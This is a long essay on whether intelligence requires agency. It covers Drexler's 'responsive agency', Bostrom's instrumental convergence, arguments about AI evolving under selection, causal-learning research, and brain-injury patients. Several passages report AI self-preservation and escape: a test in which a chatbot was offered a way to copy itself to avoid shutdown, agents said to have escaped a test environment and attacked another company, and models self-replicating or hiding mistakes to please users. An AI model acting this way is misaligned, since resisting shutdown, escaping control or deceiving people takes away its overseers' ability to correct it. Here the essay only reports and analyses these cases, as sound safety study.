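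In the list, "necessary" means necessary for an organism to survive or for its species to continue, which is different from being necessary for intelligence. A mule can't reproduce, for example, but it can find its way home. "Optional" means that an AI system can exist without the trait, and a pocket calculator has none of the five. The list therefore doesn't show that a system without these traits can be broadly intelligent. As evidence for that, Drexler relies on existing AI systems, which he credits with reasoning, planning and problem-solving but not with goals of their own.

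The abstract of *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* takes the opposite view, that the autonomy and general capability people want from artificial general intelligence imply recreating an organism's dependence on its environment. But it treats autonomy and generality together, while Drexler asks whether a system can have one without the other. *Self-Concern Across Scales* is closer to him on this point, although it draws on biology for ideas about AI. It grants that artificial agents don't inherit mutations, age or die, and says that even a definition of intelligence based on adaptation would not require them to.

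### The objection from origins

Even if natural selection gave animals their agency, intelligence may still require it. Pinker's comparison of eagles with jets shows why. An eagle's appetite and its wings both evolved because they helped eagles survive. Jets have no appetite, but they still need wings. An engineer couldn't have learned which of the two flight requires from the evolutionary history of eagles, because that is a question for aerodynamics. Agency could be unnecessary for intelligence, as appetite is for flight, or it could be necessary, as wings are.

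Natural selection would have produced animals with drives whether or not intelligence requires them. This is a reason to discount one argument for the constitutive reading, that all known intelligent creatures have goals and a drive to survive.

The evolutionary argument is also more convincing for some traits than for others. It readily explains why evolved creatures fear death and why a machine might not. But evolution may have favoured the ability to choose actions by their expected outcomes because it helps solve many kinds of problem, and engineers looking for good problem-solvers could arrive at it too. To some extent they already have. AlphaZero chooses a chess move by examining what would follow from it, and it acquired its skill through training rather than natural selection, which is therefore one of several sources of agency.

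### Responsive agency and where other goals come from

Drexler uses the term "responsive agency" for what current AI systems do, which is apply intelligence to a task when prompted or given a role. For example, a model asked to organise a wedding compares venues and books a caterer. It lacks independent goals and initiative, because it didn't decide that there should be a wedding and won't arrange another one unasked. It may still have agency, because it may choose the caterer for the effect on the guests. Drexler is therefore defending the idea of intelligence without goals of its own. Whether intelligence can exist without any agency is a further question, and a model that only translates a paragraph would be a better test of it.

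Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, but he distinguishes foundational agency, in which survival organises all of a creature's capacities, from contingent agency, which arises from particular design choices and conditions. He thinks the distinction matters because developers and governments can address contingent agency through training, technical limits and rules, whereas a foundational drive would be much harder to counter.

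Reinforcement learning is one source of contingent agency. The model attempts a task rather than predicting text, a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Suppose developers train a warehouse robot this way, giving it one point for each box it delivers and ending the run if its battery goes flat. Training will then favour recharging in time, so the robot learns to keep itself running even though it earns no points for recharging.

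Drexler answers in a footnote that people still specify the reward, and that a reward only adjusts the parameters and is not something the system accumulates and values. He says a program trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all. This seems right, and it means the robot has no reason to want another shift. But during a shift, the robot may well be choosing actions for their outcomes. The more developers reward success on long and varied tasks, the more reason there is to expect this kind of agency.

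Human writing is the other main source, because language models learn from text by people who want to stay alive and who pursue money, power and long-term plans. Drexler concedes that models pick up these patterns and can act on them when the context calls for it. He maintains that the patterns are easier to modify than real drives, but he gives no experimental evidence for this, and his own examples of domestic animals show that breeders have changed evolved dispositions a good deal. A model that only imitates these motives can still do real damage if it has access to real systems, such as a company's servers.

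*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mostly sets aside the question of where wants come from. According to the blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they grant that AI has no wants of its own but argue that people can still reason about it as though it did. If this method predicts a system's behaviour well, the fact that the system never evolved does not make the predictions worse. Drexler can reply that the method would make poor predictions about a system whose apparent wants change from one prompt to the next. That is an empirical question that evolutionary history can't settle.

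### Convergence is conditional

People who expect advanced AI to protect itself do not usually argue from evolution. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses that have shaped this debate.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to share them. Self-preservation is one such aim. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places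 no value on its own existence. He compares such aims to filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about.

LeCun and Zador's argument doesn't refute this one, because the sand-counting machine doesn't need a survival instinct. It only needs to recognize that it can't count sand while switched off.

Drexler's better reply is that Bostrom's convergence argument applies only to systems that *act on* final goals. A model can reason about a goal without pursuing it. For example, if asked how a sand-counting machine might avoid being switched off, it could list several methods without trying any. Drexler accepts the argument for systems that act on final goals, but complains that many people apply it to any sufficiently intelligent system.

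He is less careful with orthogonality, which he cites to support the claim that a system can be highly intelligent without autonomous goals. Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence can serve any goal, and every point on his imagined graph is an agent with a goal. He does not claim that intelligence can exist without one. Pinker's argument has the same gap, since he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and then says only that the goal comes from elsewhere.

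Bostrom's condition may also be easier to meet than Drexler suggests. Drexler describes final goals as long-term by definition, but Bostrom adds the reference to the future as a separate assumption in his argument about survival. The argument also doesn't require the agent to have invented its goal, so a goal given in a prompt might be enough. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email which said that the chatbot faced shutdown because the company had dropped that aim, and which explained how it might copy itself to a new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded that AI systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked him whether the model Claude has a survival instinct,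 he relied on an argument like Bostrom's, that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

A test of this kind can't reveal an instinct, because the researchers supplied both the final goal and the means of escape. In that respect Drexler is right. But the researchers supplied the goal in a few sentences, and customers could also give an agent a goal that way. An agent with a month-long job has some reason to avoid shutdown for a month, unless its designers have made it stop when told to.

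Readers of Boudry's essay, which quotes Drexler with approval, raised the same worry. One pointed out that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period keeps doubling. Another cited an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This reader described the agents' behaviour as functional self-preservation and thought it required only great competence at a task, not malice. In Drexler's terms that would be contingent agency, and it still led to an attack on another company.

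### Breeding and going feral

Drexler's contrast between selecting organisms and adjusting parameters leaves out the selection done by companies, which keep some models, retire others and build on the successful ones. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and the differences are heritable. He expected the result to be selfish AI that seeks dominance.

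Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet the conditions, but they deny the conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, so these systems are domesticated in the biologist's sense. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI for lethality. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

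This is a better version of Drexler's argument, since it doesn't depend on whether selection acts on parameters or on whole systems. Drexler compares AI development to animal breeding, and he worries that systems will become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them. That worry counts against Boudry's claim that a deployed language model can't really deceive because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. If a company keeps the versions that users like best, it may keep a version because that version hides its mistakes convincingly.

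The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the breeding comparison is too comforting. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their paper *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), explains the difference. Breeders chose animals for traits that didn't affect human control, such as milk yield in cows, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system to deceive people and escape. Any imperfect control over reproduction also favours whatever gets past it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

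*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers Boudry's critical commentary by arguing that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find in advance. Boudry says that dog breeders have always judged dogs this way, which is true, but one bad dog can do only limited harm. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, while granting that this isn't yet a product of evolution.

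The two sides disagree about how soon evolution might give AI drives of its own, but neither expects intelligence alone to produce them. The biologists note that the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence, and they think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches human abilities. This supports Drexler's argument that selfish drives and intelligence have separate sources.

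### An existence claim

Drexler thinks his opponents have to show that *every* sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he has to show only that *some* designs let capable systems stay within bounds. This is the right kind of argument against the claim that intelligence requires independent goals, because one clear counterexample would refute that claim.

But existing systems are counterexamples only up to their own level of ability. Drexler says that responsive agency remains viable at every level, including for projects on the scale of a civilisation. As support, he describes dividing large tasks so that some models draft alternative plans, others help people compare them, people choose, and further models carry out limited jobs and report the results. He points out that human organisations already work like this. But every position in a human organisation is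 filled by someone with goals and initiative, so the success of these organisations can't show that the positions could be filled by something without those traits.

The uneven burden also helps less against people who worry about AI risk. They don't need to claim that every capable system will be dangerous, since one might be enough. And a safe design may exist without anyone choosing to build it. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists when people would want agents as one of the important topics he says little about. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* likewise cites pressures towards building agents against his earlier proposal for AI made up of separate services. Chai and Railton observe that developers increasingly rely on agency because it gives systems capacities that passive ones lack. These points support the practical reading, on which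 systems without agency lose out, but they don't count against Drexler's existence claim.

The guide drew both praise and criticism. One commenter said the first version of Drexler's essay had changed their thinking on AI's existential risk more than anything since the release of ChatGPT. Another recalled that Drexler had come last in an assessment of seven futurists' predictions from 1995. That record is a reason to be cautious about his forecasts, including his forecast that responsive agency will remain the default, but it doesn't affect whether Bostrom's argument is conditional. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of a companion essay said the terms were unclear in its slogan that intelligence is a resource and not an entity. The slogan does suggest a false choice, since an engineer is both a resource to her firm and a person.

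Some AI safety researchers pose a more serious challenge, arguing that long tasks make something like wanting unavoidable. A system that runs a building project for a year will meet late deliveries, bad weather and mistakes in the plans, and each time it must find another way to finish the building. From the outside, this looks much like wanting the building finished. It is certainly agency, and if general intelligence includes the ability to complete such a project, it requires at least that much agency. It does not require the system to have wanted a building before it took on the project, or to look for another project afterward.

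## Learning by acting: kittens, infants and models trained on text

A thinker might have needed to act in order to learn, even if it can now think without acting. The best-known evidence for this developmental reading is an experiment on kittens.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein asked whether an animal can learn to guide its movements by sight just from seeing its surroundings change, or whether it has to cause the changes itself. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until then. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lighted drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. Bars and chains connected the harness to a small gondola holding the other kitten, so that when the first kitten moved or turned, the second moved or turned by the same amount. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but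 only the walking kitten controlled what they saw.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens' reactions to what they saw. When they lowered the kittens towards a table, those that had walked stretched out their paws before touching it, but those that had ridden did not. They also used a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials, while their partners chose the deep side about half the time. After two days of running free in a lighted room, the kittens that had ridden passed the tests too.

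Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of this work, their experiment has become iconic among people who think perception depends on action.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues addressed the possibility that riding in a gondola had made the kittens in the original experiment timid or passive in general. They let each of their own kittens walk with one eye open and ride with the other open. The kittens later passed the visual cliff test when using the first eye and failed it when using the second. A timid kitten would have failed with either eye. The result also limits what the original experiment can show about intelligence, since covering one eye presumably doesn't make a kitten less intelligent.

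A second objection, which has held up better, came from Richard Walk and colleagues, who suggested in 1988 that the kittens in the gondola had paid less attention. They tested kittens that couldn't walk around. Some watched toy cars on a track, and others could start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side. So walking isn't necessary for this skill, although these kittens still actively directed their attention, and some controlled the cart.

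Researchers also disagree about what the gondola kittens in the 1963 experiment lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises the possibility that they had the same visual experiences as their partners but had not yet learned to connect those experiences with commands to their muscles. The gondola kittens could also move their eyes, so they weren't completely inactive. In a later progress report, Hein considered whether all visually guided movement depends on eye movements to develop. If it does, the experiment compared more action with less, and did not test what an animal could learn without acting at all.

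The evidence from people is similarly mixed. In one experiment, adults wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other researchers found that people could adapt without moving, and by the late 1970s most researchers thought that self-produced movement helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock thought that movement matters only because of the information it provides.

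Infants do seem to need practice of their own. Karen Adolph found that babies who had learned to avoid dangerous drops while crawling had to learn this again when they began to walk. But they were learning what their own bodies could do, and walking had changed that. Broader intelligence seems to depend less on moving about. Children with the intermediate form of spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, never walk unaided, yet their intelligence usually falls in the normal range. These children still look, reach and ask for things, so they don't show that a child could learn without acting.

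### Mitchell's argument

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023), in *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence*, an extract from his book *Free Agents*, gives a more general reason to think that intelligence depends on action. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence includes acting appropriately in new situations, which requires an understanding of what causes what.
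2. Passive observation cannot provide this understanding. However regularly Y follows X, the only way to be sure that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens.
3. A system that only receives data cannot carry out such tests.
4. Therefore general intelligence will not arise in a system that only receives data.

Mitchell concludes that machines may have to develop general intelligence by acting as agents. He thinks software acting in a simulated environment might be enough, without a physical body. He also suggests that limited time, energy and experience force animals to look for general causal principles instead of relying on millions of examples.

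His first premise is partly a matter of definition, because he measures intelligent behaviour by an agent's goals. His evidence for it is that AI systems of the time failed on problems unlike their training data, and newer systems have weakened that evidence. The second premise doesn't depend on this definition or on those failures, and it contains an important truth about evidence.

### What watching cannot reveal

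Suppose a red lamp and a green lamp stand in a window. Each is lit on half of all evenings, and on 90 per cent of evenings they are either both lit or both unlit. The red lamp might control the green one, which usually copies it, or the green lamp might control the red one. In either case, someone watching from the street would see both lit on 45 per cent of evenings, both unlit on 45 per cent, and each lit alone on 5 per cent, so even years of watching would not show which lamp controls the other.

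Going inside and switching the red lamp on by hand would settle it:

| | Green is on when red happens to be on | Green is on when someone switches red on |
|---|---|---|
| Red controls green | 90% | 90% |
| Green controls red | 90% | 50% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(green | red) is the probability that the green lamp is on given that an observer sees the red lamp on, and P(green | do(red)) is the probability that the green lamp is on given that someone has switched the red lamp on.

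Mitchell's second premise is still too strong. Someone who could see that the green lamp always comes on a second after the red one, or that a wire runs from the red lamp to a relay behind the green one, would have good reason to think that the red lamp controls the green one. Nobody has ever moved the Moon to see what happens to the tides, but physicists know that it causes them. They rely on a theory of gravity that people have tested partly by experiment, so Mitchell could reply that somebody had to intervene somewhere. But he needs the stronger claim that the learner has to intervene.

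### A model that mistakes its actions for evidence

The difference between seeing and doing also matters when a model learns by watching and then starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Because every box the expert opened contained the prize, the model becomes certain that its own box does too, although the probability is only one half.

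The DeepMind researchers call this a self-delusion. They also simulated it with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. In one run of twenty pulls, a model that imitated her without knowing which arm was best pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times, although it paid out only five times.

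The model kept pulling arm 3 because it treated its own pulls as though the expert had made them. If the expert pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of three, since 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The model applies both factors to its own pulls, so each losing pull doubles the odds, and it becomes more confident in arm 3 whether it wins or loses. Ortega and colleagues corrected this by making the model treat its own choices as interventions, so that it learned only from their results. All three runs with the correction ended up favouring the best arm, compared with one of three without it.

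Ortega and colleagues applied the same point to language models, whose earlier output becomes part of the text they are continuing. A model that invents a restaurant's menu may then treat it as evidence of what the restaurant serves. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear. Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method that avoids the delusion, but it requires an expert who can say what she would have done at each point. In 2021 they considered learning to act from recordings alone an open problem.

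This is a serious difficulty for imitation, but it doesn't show that a passive learner lacks knowledge. The model's predictions were correct as long as the expert was choosing the actions. It went wrong only when it chose them itself and didn't account for having less information than she did. Acting well takes more than good prediction, but it doesn't follow that understanding does too.

### Learning to experiment without experimenting

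Two years later, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system could learn how to experiment just by studying someone else's experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections differed from world to world. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's actions.

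The researchers made sure that D never influenced E in the training examples, even indirectly. They then let the learner act in worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. It experimented on the variables, discovered the connection and used it to increase E, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simple rules such as repeating whatever had worked best or relying on correlations. It had learned how to discover causal connections, including one it had never encountered.

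In a harder test with ten variables, a signal marked five as relevant, and the learner experimented on only those five, even in combinations that were new to it. Another task was to find the odd object out. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, saw four worked examples in which colour or shape determined the answer. It could then find out by experiment that texture mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

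These results show that a learner can learn how to experiment before it has done anything, which contradicts a strong version of Mitchell's argument, that experimenting is the only way to learn how. The learner still had to intervene when it faced a new system, so the results don't show that watching is enough to understand one. Lampinen and colleagues expect active learning to be generally more efficient and reliable. Their artificial worlds were also far simpler than a laboratory or a workplace.

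### What a capable agent must know

More recently, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied what a system must know if it can act well. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define this model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given result, for every action, situation and result.

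The proof shows how to extract this estimate by giving the agent goals and observing its choices. Suppose a robot has to press a faulty lift button 100 times, and the button works 70 per cent of the time. Before it starts, the robot must commit to the button working either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. If *r* is 10, a capable robot chooses "more than 10", and if *r* is 90, it chooses "at most 90". It switches when *r* is close to 70, which reveals its estimate of the button's reliability. A robot without this estimate would have no basis for deciding when to switch.

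The theorem limits how far the extracted estimate P̂ can be from the truth:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here *n* is the largest number of successive steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For example, if P is 0.7, *n* is 101 and δ is 0, the error is at most about 0.065. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

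The requirement that goals have several steps is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not contain a world model, since it can do well by knowing which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely that is. So a system can have a simple kind of agency while knowing very little about the world.

The theorem shows that a capable agent must have knowledge of its environment, but not that intelligence requires agency. A harbour pilot who can bring a ship to any berth on request must know the harbour, but a nautical chart may contain the same information without steering ships. Similarly, a complete table of what each action would lead to is a world model, though it has no goals and chooses nothing. Richens and colleagues themselves describe oracles that only answer questions as essentially world models. An engineer would have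 to add a goal and a way of choosing actions to turn such a model into an agent.

The theorem doesn't support the developmental reading either, because it holds however the agent acquired its knowledge. The pilot, for example, might have learned the harbour from the chart. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents on records of random movements through an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate world model from the agents' choices.

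Acting also doesn't guarantee the causal understanding that Mitchell wants. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue its goals as well as possible without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If none of its actions could switch one lamp without affecting the other, it might never find out which lamp controlled the other, and it might never need to. An agent does need this knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment, such as a new switch on the red lamp.

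The 2025 proof assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain a model. This makes the theorem relevant to more realistic systems, but the direction of the implication is the same. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that researchers also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, which need not satisfy the definition in the proof.

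### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree that intelligence depends on interaction but, unlike some people who hold that view, don't think it requires a body. Grounding, in their sense, connects symbols to something outside them, which gives the symbols a consistent meaning. For a program without a body, the word "overdrawn" could get its meaning from an account balance that changes when the program makes a payment.

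They say that intelligence consists of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality and learning from experience. Language models show that prediction doesn't require grounding. They argue that the other three do, but that a digital environment can provide it. They imagine an agent on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It writes and sells software, compares the returns from different kinds of work, and asks a person to do anything it can't do itself, such as verify an identity. The person follows its instructions but contributes no ideas.

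This is a good case against requiring a body. It is also a reply to those who start from the living cell. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and think a digital goal could take its place if it were demanding enough. They do not require independent goals either, and say that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

But they include motivation in their definition of intelligence, so they assume at least that much agency from the start. Someone who defines general intelligence as broad cognitive competence can leave motivation out. Their remaining argument is that a system must interact with an environment to understand causes, and that without interaction it could not generalise beyond its training. Lampinen's learner is a problem for this argument, at least as it applies to training, because it dealt correctly with a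 causal connection absent from its training. It still had to interact with the new world to find that connection.

### Whose experiments?

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Someone who has never treated a sailor can learn from Lind's account that citrus fruit cures scurvy. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the results of an experiment are still data about an intervention, not mere observations, when someone only reads about them.

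The text that language models learn from includes many accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, such as scientific papers, repair manuals and complaints about recipes that went wrong. Even if Mitchell is right that causal knowledge ultimately comes from intervention, and there would be little of it if nobody had ever acted, it doesn't follow that each intelligent system has to intervene for itself.

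Mitchell could reply that human readers have been acting since birth. They understand Lind's report because they have eaten fruit, felt ill and seen what happens when they try something. A system that had never acted might learn to repeat the report without understanding it. This worry is reasonable, and the example of well-read people cannot answer it. Lampinen's learner is better evidence, because it had no earlier experience of acting and still applied what it had learned correctly in a new situation. But its world contained only a few variables, and medicine and engineering are far more complex.

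It is hard to tell from today's language models whether text is enough, because developers usually train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the models act. Chinchilla had no such training when it took the odd-one-out test. It could still experiment using what it had learned from text, though it needed worked examples with explanations.

Other people's experiments are a poor way to learn to control one's own body. Nobody learns to swim from a book, however accurate, because swimmers have to find out how their own arms and legs move them through the water. The gondola kittens and Adolph's infants needed to learn the same sort of thing. A machine that controls a new robot arm will also need to test it, or use measurements from someone who has. A historian of medicine has no comparable reason to repeat Lind's trial.

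## Patients whose intelligence outlasted initiative or memory

Even if people have to act to become intelligent, they might stay intelligent without acting. Children need years of conversation to learn a first language, but an adult who spends a year alone still knows hers. Researchers can study what people need to stay intelligent by looking at brain injuries, which sometimes take away an adult's initiative or ability to form new memories long after the person has learned to read, calculate and reason.

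The doctors who described these patients were trying to explain motivation, memory and personality. They weren't asking whether intelligence requires agency, so applying their cases to that question requires inferences beyond their reports.

### A professor who waited for questions

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Michel Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and fine food. Within a few weeks he lost his enthusiasm for all of it. He still taught occasionally and went to board meetings, but never spoke up at them. At appointments he sat silent and motionless until the neurologist asked him something, and then he usually gave a brief and very appropriate answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always replied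 that he had been thinking of nothing. In more than seven years he never began a conversation with the neurologist.

A scan showed that several tiny strokes had damaged both sides of his brain, especially the head of the caudate nucleus. The caudate is one of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help start and control movement. His memory and concentration were normal and his intellectual level was high, though Habib gives no IQ score. He did badly on only one test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People taking it sort cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which counts, and learn only whether each choice was right. After 50 attempts he still hadn't found the first rule.

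Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who developed it after toxic damage to the brain, mainly to the globus pallidus, another of the basal ganglia. They could move almost normally and had normal intellectual capacities, but they did very little until someone stimulated them. Habib recounts that a 19-year-old woman in Corsica, with similar damage from carbon monoxide, lay under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she didn't move as the shade shifted. According to Medical Xpress (2013), a study of 13 patients found that they could often do maths, sing a song or recall memories when prompted, although they might have no spontaneous thoughts at all.

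These cases are good evidence that someone can keep a great deal of intelligence without initiative. But the professor's card-sorting result is a reason for caution. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, and in this test nobody suggests which rules to try. A man who doesn't start thoughts of his own might fail for that reason, in which case losing his initiative also reduced his intelligence. However, *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a report on one such patient, notes that although the syndrome often comes with problems in planning and controlling thought, some patients lose only initiative.

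### What a prompt restores

Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, say that outside stimulation can reverse the deficit completely. Habib is less sure, because prompting sometimes fails. The neurologists who treated the Corsican woman found that an activity tends to stop unless someone keeps encouraging the patient. Such a patient may answer a hard question well but can't be left alone with a long job, so the injury removes much of the patient's operational autonomy as well as initiative.

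Researchers disagree about why a prompt helps. Laplane thought that the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and that damage to them leaves it underactive. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned seven patients and found reduced metabolism in the front of the brain. Habib thinks that motivation is a separate function, carried out by a circuit that turns the emotional value of things into action. He cites a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which is part of that circuit. The strokes impaired the man's initiative, memory and abstract reasoning. His memory and reasoning recovered over the following year, but his initiative did not.

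Whichever explanation is right, the salesman's reasoning can't have depended on his initiative, because it returned while he still did nothing unless someone urged him.

It is less clear how far these patients lose their goals. Habib describes a retired police officer with similar brain damage who showed no sign of needs or desires and no concern about his condition. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. His test results were normal, apart from moderate difficulty on tests of frontal lobe function. He may be the closest medical case to an intelligent person without a drive to go on existing, although his body still maintained itself. The professor, by contrast, said that he did things because he ought to, which suggests that he still had some standards of his own. Goals can also survive without initiative. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After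 Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but can't get started.

A patient who is asked for the sum of two numbers tries to get it right, and so is acting for a purpose, at least until the answer is finished. These cases therefore separate intelligence from initiative, and perhaps from independent goals, but not from all agency. *Disconnecting force from money* complicates this because it hypothesizes that the patients have trouble turning an expected reward into action, which would be damage to agency itself. But following an instruction correctly still seems to involve aiming at something, even if no reward would have moved the patient to do it.

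### H.M.

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a man with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. The operation made his seizures less disabling but left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that his IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 112 about nineteen months after it. His milder seizures may explain the rise, so it doesn't necessarily mean that surgery made him more intelligent.

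The psychologist Brenda Milner found no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning in H.M., and his motivation was excellent. But he scored only 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He thought it was still March 1953, and he did not remember a conversation he had been having just before he entered the room. Whenever he turned to a new task, he forgot the previous one. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* says that he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds.

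He could still learn some things. In a later experiment, Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done it before. His general intelligence also lasted. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

He was not an isolated case. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with severe memory loss from damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the inner temporal lobe. Their IQs ranged from 99 to 112, and they had no other cognitive problems.

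H.M. lost most of his ability to learn, but he kept a large stored state, including his vocabulary and childhood memories, and he needed it to understand Milner's questions. Nothing in the report suggests that he lost the wish to live. His case therefore shows that a person can remain intelligent without learning new facts, but it doesn't test the other two senses of persistence.

Another of Scoville and Milner's patients, D.C., was a doctor with paranoid schizophrenia who had an IQ of 122 after a similar operation. He told Milner that the hospital looked unfamiliar because he had arrived only the night before. This was a sensible inference, but he had been there for six weeks and did not remember it. Someone with this kind of memory loss can solve a problem when all the information is in front of him, but he can't do a job that depends on last week's events unless someone else keeps track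 of them.

IQ tests mostly avoid that difficulty, because each question is short and the examiner supplies what the person needs. They may also miss subtler problems. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* argues that H.M. had difficulties with language despite his normal scores.

### E.V.R.

The most serious challenge to relying on test scores is the case of an accountant known as E.V.R., whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) say he was prudent and responsible until 35, when an operation to remove a brain tumour damaged the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. He had also been a happily married father of two and a community leader, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a more recent study of similar patients.

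After the operation he went through two divorces in two years, drifted through several jobs, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner. *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which summarises his case, adds that he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. Yet his IQ was over 130, and he did so well on tests that people thought he was malingering.

Unlike the professor, E.V.R. had plenty of initiative but used it badly. One explanation is that ordinary tests miss a part of intelligence that people need to run their own lives. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield reached a similar view decades earlier, after studying K.M., a 27-year-old man who had lost both frontal lobes to surgery for epilepsy. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of intelligence research, reports that his IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 afterwards. Hebb and Penfield thought the available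 tests were inadequate, so they didn't conclude that he was unharmed. They proposed studying initiative and the ability to plan one's affairs.

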